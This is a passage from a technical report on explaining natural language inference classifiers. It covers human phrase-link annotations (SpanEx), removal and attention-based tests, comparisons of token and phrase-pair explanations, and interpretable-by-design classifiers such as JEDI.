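Neutral pairs generally had lower comprehensiveness than contradictions. Heyen and colleagues suggest that removing words from a neutral pair often leaves another neutral pair, so the probability of the neutral label hardly falls even if the explanation is right. This depends on which words are removed. With the caption from the running example and the neutral hypothesis "They are smiling at their parents", deleting "smiling" leaves the pair neutral, but deleting "at their parents" leaves "They are smiling", which the caption entails.

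### Links drawn by people

Ray Choudhury and colleagues created a dataset called SpanEx to study the connections that highlights omit. It has 7,071 examples, 3,865 from SNLI and 3,206 from FEVER, where evidence from Wikipedia serves as the premise and a claim as the hypothesis. Three annotators per example linked phrases across the two texts and labeled each relation as synonym, antonym or hypernym (a more general expression), noting which text had the more general phrase.

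For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the long links connect "two women" with "two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The short links connect "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". In the example used throughout this report, an annotator would presumably mark "children" and "kids" as synonyms and "smiling" and "frowning" as antonyms.

The relations simplify those in natural logic, with "antonym" covering both of natural logic's kinds of exclusion. Annotators knew the correct label and had to choose links that fit it. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, while an entailment needed a counterpart in the premise for everything in the hypothesis. A neutral pair needed something in the hypothesis that was more specific than its counterpart or had none. The annotators were therefore justifying a label they already knew, which may differ from how people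 work one out.

Annotators agreed much more on how words were related than on which words to link. In SNLI, all three annotators drew only 11% of the short links identically. When they did, their agreement on the type of relation was 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They drew 24% of the long links identically, or 65% if the phrases only had to share a word at each end. A method may well disagree with one annotator's links but agree with another's.

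### Do models rely on the linked phrases?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of BERT and RoBERTa, then removed linked phrases and measured how much the predicted probability fell per removed token. They compared this with removing two random phrases, one from each text, and with removing one linked phrase and one random phrase from the other text. The second comparison is stricter because, if a model relied on only one of the texts, removing both linked phrases should lower the probability no more than removing one of them and a random phrase.

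For SNLI, the average falls were:

| Label and relation | Short links | Long links | One linked, one random | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: antonyms | 0.215 | 0.088 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Neutral: premise more general | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| Entailment: hypothesis more general | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| Entailment: synonyms | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.042 |

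The figures for random phrases come from long phrases, so the long links are the fairer comparison. A short link usually consists of two content words, while a long one also contains words such as "the", which lower the average per token. Even the long links did more damage than random phrases for contradictions and neutral pairs, but they did less for entailments.

The straight classifier from the example with the man and the dog suggests a reason. Removing the linked words "man" and "person" halves its output, while removing "man" and "animal" reduces it to zero. A classifier that matches words correctly can therefore lose more output when the wrong pair is removed, which makes the correct links look unimportant in a removal test. The real models may have failed the test for other reasons, but low scores on entailments don't show that they didn't use the links.

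High scores on contradictions also give no evidence about the named relation. They show only that the models rely on words in both sentences. The adding classifier loses all of its output when "smiling" and "frowning" are removed together, but only about half when one of them is removed with an irrelevant word. It would therefore pass the stricter comparison even though it does not relate the two words to each other.

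Long links failed in FEVER too, where random phrases mostly did more damage than the linked ones. Short links worked better. Antonym phrases averaged 6.5 tokens in FEVER, compared with 4.4 in SNLI, and Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that many of the tokens in the FEVER phrases were irrelevant.

Two other results support the idea that good models use the words people link. Links that all three annotators drew affected predictions more than links that only one drew. On FEVER, the two models that relied least on the relevant links also had the lowest F1 scores on the annotated examples, 69% and 47%. The other four scored at least 81%.

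### Finding links in attention

Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tried to extract phrase links from a model without human help. Their method uses attention heads, the parallel copies of self-attention within a layer:

1. Choose the head in the last layer that contributes most to the predicted class.
2. Draw a network of tokens, keeping only the attention weights between tokens in different texts.
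3. Divide the tokens into groups whose members have stronger connections with one another than chance would produce. The Louvain algorithm, originally a tool for finding communities in large networks, does this.
4. In each group, join neighbouring tokens into phrases and pair the phrases from one text with those from the other. Rank the pairs by the total attention between them.

For a premise about "one tan girl with a wool hat" and the hypothesis "A boy runs into a wall", the top link was between "One tan girl" and "a boy", which is a good reason for a contradiction. For a premise about a family enjoying ocean waves and the hypothesis "A family is at the beach", the top link was between "ocean waves" and "beach". But for a hypothesis about the same family in a restaurant, the top link was between "feeling" and "is", which doesn't explain how the sentences are related.

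The models kept their accuracy much better when given only the phrases from the top three links than when given only random phrases. But removing the phrases from the top links lowered the predicted probability less than removing random ones did. The explanations were therefore often sufficient, meaning they contained enough evidence for the label, but not comprehensive, because the rest of the text often contained enough evidence as well.

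The links also may not describe how a model compared the phrases. Self-attention has mixed the tokens' vectors by the last layer, so strong attention between "girl" and "boy" may also reflect other words. The method also doesn't show how the linked words are related, so the reader has to supply the fact that a girl is not a boy.

### Tokens, token pairs and phrase pairs compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared three types of explanation on SNLI and FEVER: single tokens, token pairs, and phrase pairs found with the Louvain algorithm. They calculated each type for BERT and BART in three ways, from Shapley values, attention weights and a method related to integrated gradients, which gives twelve comparisons across the two datasets. A phrase pair contains more words than a single token,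 so they gave every type the same number of distinct tokens.

Comprehensiveness measured how often removing the selected tokens changed the label. Single tokens did best in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. Phrase pairs never did best, probably because phrases include words that the prediction doesn't depend on. Sufficiency measured how often the selected tokens alone preserved the label. Phrase pairs did best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. On FEVER, token pairs and phrase pairs often had trouble beating random selections.

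Both tests turn the pairs back into a list of tokens, so an explanation that linked "smiling" with "kids" and "children" with "frowning" would get the same result as one with the correct links. The tests show which type of explanation finds the most important words, but not whether a method pairs those words as the model does.

The third property, agreement with people, does take the links into account. Sun and colleagues compared the ranked pairs with the human links in SpanEx using average precision, which is 100% if all the human links come first in the ranking. The results for SNLI were:

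| Model and explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, token pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| BERT, phrase pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| BART, token pairs | 32.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 13.8 |
| BART, phrase pairs | 37.4 | 47.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |

Phrase pairs from attention came closest to the human links. The advantage of phrases is less clear with the other two scoring methods, because random phrase pairs also match the human links better than random token pairs do. For BERT, phrase pairs based on Shapley values did worse than random phrase pairs.

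Agreement on single tokens was much less informative. On SNLI, single-token explanations of BERT scored between 70.7% and 77.6%, while random tokens scored 76.3%. The links people marked presumably cover so many words in a short pair that almost any selection of tokens matches them. Agreement on links is a better test, but it still measures plausibility.

Sun and colleagues tested the fourth property, simulatability, with a second network rather than with people. They trained it to predict the first network's labels from text marked to show what the explanation had selected. Phrase pairs helped most in the majority of comparisons. With BERT on SNLI, they raised the second network's F1 by 2.0 to 4.2 points, compared with 1.0 to 2.7 for single tokens and 0.6 to 1.9 for token pairs.

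Part of this benefit may arise because the explanations reveal the answers. The second network also received explanations for the predictions it had to guess, and a method selects different words depending on the predicted label. If marked pairs of opposites usually accompany a contradiction, the network can learn that pattern without learning how the first model works. Hase and Bansal withheld such explanations in their study of students for this reason. Sun and colleagues consider the risk small because the markers add no new words. The ranking also depended on the format. Phrase pairs lost their lead in some comparisons when Sun and colleagues appended the selected words to the end of the text instead of marking them in place.

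They measured the last property, complexity, by the entropy of the scores, which is low when a few items have most of the total and high when the scores are nearly equal. Single tokens and phrase pairs had similar entropy, generally lower than that of token pairs. Lower entropy makes the top items easier to pick out, but entropy does not measure how long or how clear each item is.

Phrase pairs did best on most properties, mainly sufficiency, agreement with people and usefulness to another network. Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the comparison, suggests combining the types of explanation because single tokens are still better at identifying words whose removal changes the label.

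### Classifiers with explanations built in

Instead of explaining a finished model, researchers can design one whose answer depends on its explanation. Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, did this with a classifier called JEDI. One of their examples has a premise about the Ottawa Sun, a newspaper that Toronto Sun Publishing Corporation acquired in 1988. The hypothesis places the acquisition in the late nineties. JEDI handles such a pair as follows:

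1. It processes both texts and makes an overall prediction. If this is "neutral", it stops and gives that answer.
2. Otherwise, it picks out phrases in the premise that each express one fact, such as the acquisition in 1988.
3. It decides whether each phrase entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.
4. It answers "contradiction" only if that was the overall prediction and at least one phrase contradicts the hypothesis. The same rule applies to "entailment". In all other cases, it answers "neutral".

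Training this classifier requires examples with the relevant phrases marked. Popovič and Färber had a language model mark them in ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset, after giving it the correct labels. They compared JEDI with an ordinary DeBERTa classifier and with two other designs, one that judges whole sentences of the premise and one that labels each premise token as evidence for entailment, for contradiction or for neither:

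| Classifier | ANLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeBERTa | 68.1% | 79.1% |
| JEDI, facts | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| JEDI, whole sentences | 67.9% | 83.1% |
| Token labels | 65.8% | 33.0% |

The token classifier is the most interesting comparison for word-level explanations because its answer follows from its token labels by a simple rule, so the labels are not an approximation made afterwards. It did as well as JEDI on ANLI, but on HANS it scored far below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer. A classifier can therefore have poor reasons for its answers even when its explanations determine those answers exactly.

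JEDI avoids most of this failure, but it is slightly less accurate than ordinary DeBERTa on both datasets. Using whole sentences nearly removes the loss of accuracy on ANLI and gives the best result on HANS, but makes the explanations less specific.

JEDI's explanations also cover only part of the decision. An ordinary, unexplained network makes the overall prediction in the first step, and the selected phrase can only confirm or block it. This step contributes a lot to accuracy, which fell to 59.7% on ANLI without it. Neutral predictions made in this step come with no phrase. JEDI also treats the hypothesis as a whole, so it can select the acquisition in 1988 without showing that "late nineties" conflicts with it. Still, it gives the relation between part of the premise and the hypothesis, which a token score never does.

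### Exact word scores

Tongloy and colleagues designed a transformer whose word scores can be calculated exactly with integrated gradients, which normally gives an approximation. Their network replaces softmax and the other nonlinear steps with squares, products and divisions. If the divisors are fixed at their values for the actual input, each class probability is a polynomial in the strengths of the words, and 100 gradient calculations give the integral exactly, apart from a rounding error of at most 10⁻¹³. The word scores then add up to the class probability minus about one third, the probability a class gets without any information.

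The network labelled 77.5% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, about as many as an ordinary transformer of the same size. Both are far less accurate than the smallest DeBERTa, but they also lack its general training on large amounts of text. Deleting words gave these results:

| Network and scores | Label changes without the top word | Label changes without the five lowest words |
|---|---|---|
| New network, exact scores | 44% | 1% |
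| New network, gradient × input | 43% | 6% |
| New network, leave-one-out | 53% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, integrated gradients | 31% | 10% |

The exact scores identified unimportant words well. They were no better at finding the most important word than gradient × input on the same network, and worse than leave-one-out. In one of three training runs, the separator between the two sentences ranked as the most important "word" in 21% of pairs.

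Exact scores can be worse at predicting the effect of deleting a word because they are exact for a slightly different function, in which the divisors stay fixed. Deleting a word changes the divisors. Tongloy and colleagues therefore claim exactness only for the sum of the scores, not for the ranking.

Exact scores also don't preserve the relation between two words. The polynomial may contain a term that multiplies the strength of "smiling" by that of "frowning", which would be direct evidence that the network combines them. Integrated gradients splits this term between the two words, so the term can't be identified from the final scores.

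### Models that write their answers

Sun and colleagues trained BART, which can also generate text, to choose a label. They left out larger language models that generate text one token at a time because the calculations would have taken too much computing power. A model that writes an explanation as well as a label can state a relation in words, for example that nobody smiles and frowns at once, but it is hard to tell whether that explanation describes how the model chose the label.

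Sun describes G-TEx, a system that uses attribution scores to guide written explanations. It starts with a text-generation model such as T5, trained to predict labels, and extracts the tokens, token pairs or phrase pairs most important to the model's predictions. An added layer feeds these back into the model, which then learns from human-written examples to produce both a label and an explanation.

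One test of faithfulness is to insert a word into the input. If the label changes, the explanation should mention the new word. Suppose inserting "barely" before "smiling" changes the label from contradiction to neutral. An explanation that doesn't mention "barely" then leaves out a word that affected the prediction.

On e-SNLI, token pairs and phrase pairs improved the explanations more than single tokens did. On ComVE, where a model must decide which of two statements makes sense, single tokens worked best. This fits the idea that links between words matter more when the label depends on comparing two texts. The test is limited, though, because an explanation can mention "barely" and still be wrong about its role. Some researchers argue that such tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent.

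Sun's system CLUE addresses a related task, fact-checking, in which a model compares a claim with two pieces of evidence. CLUE finds phrase pairs that agree or conflict and has a language model use them to explain why it is uncertain. One version includes the pairs in the instructions, and another also directs the model's attention to them. The second version's explanations were more faithful in a similar word-insertion test, but people found the first version's more helpful. Sun suspects the extracted phrases were too fragmentary and left out context readers needed.
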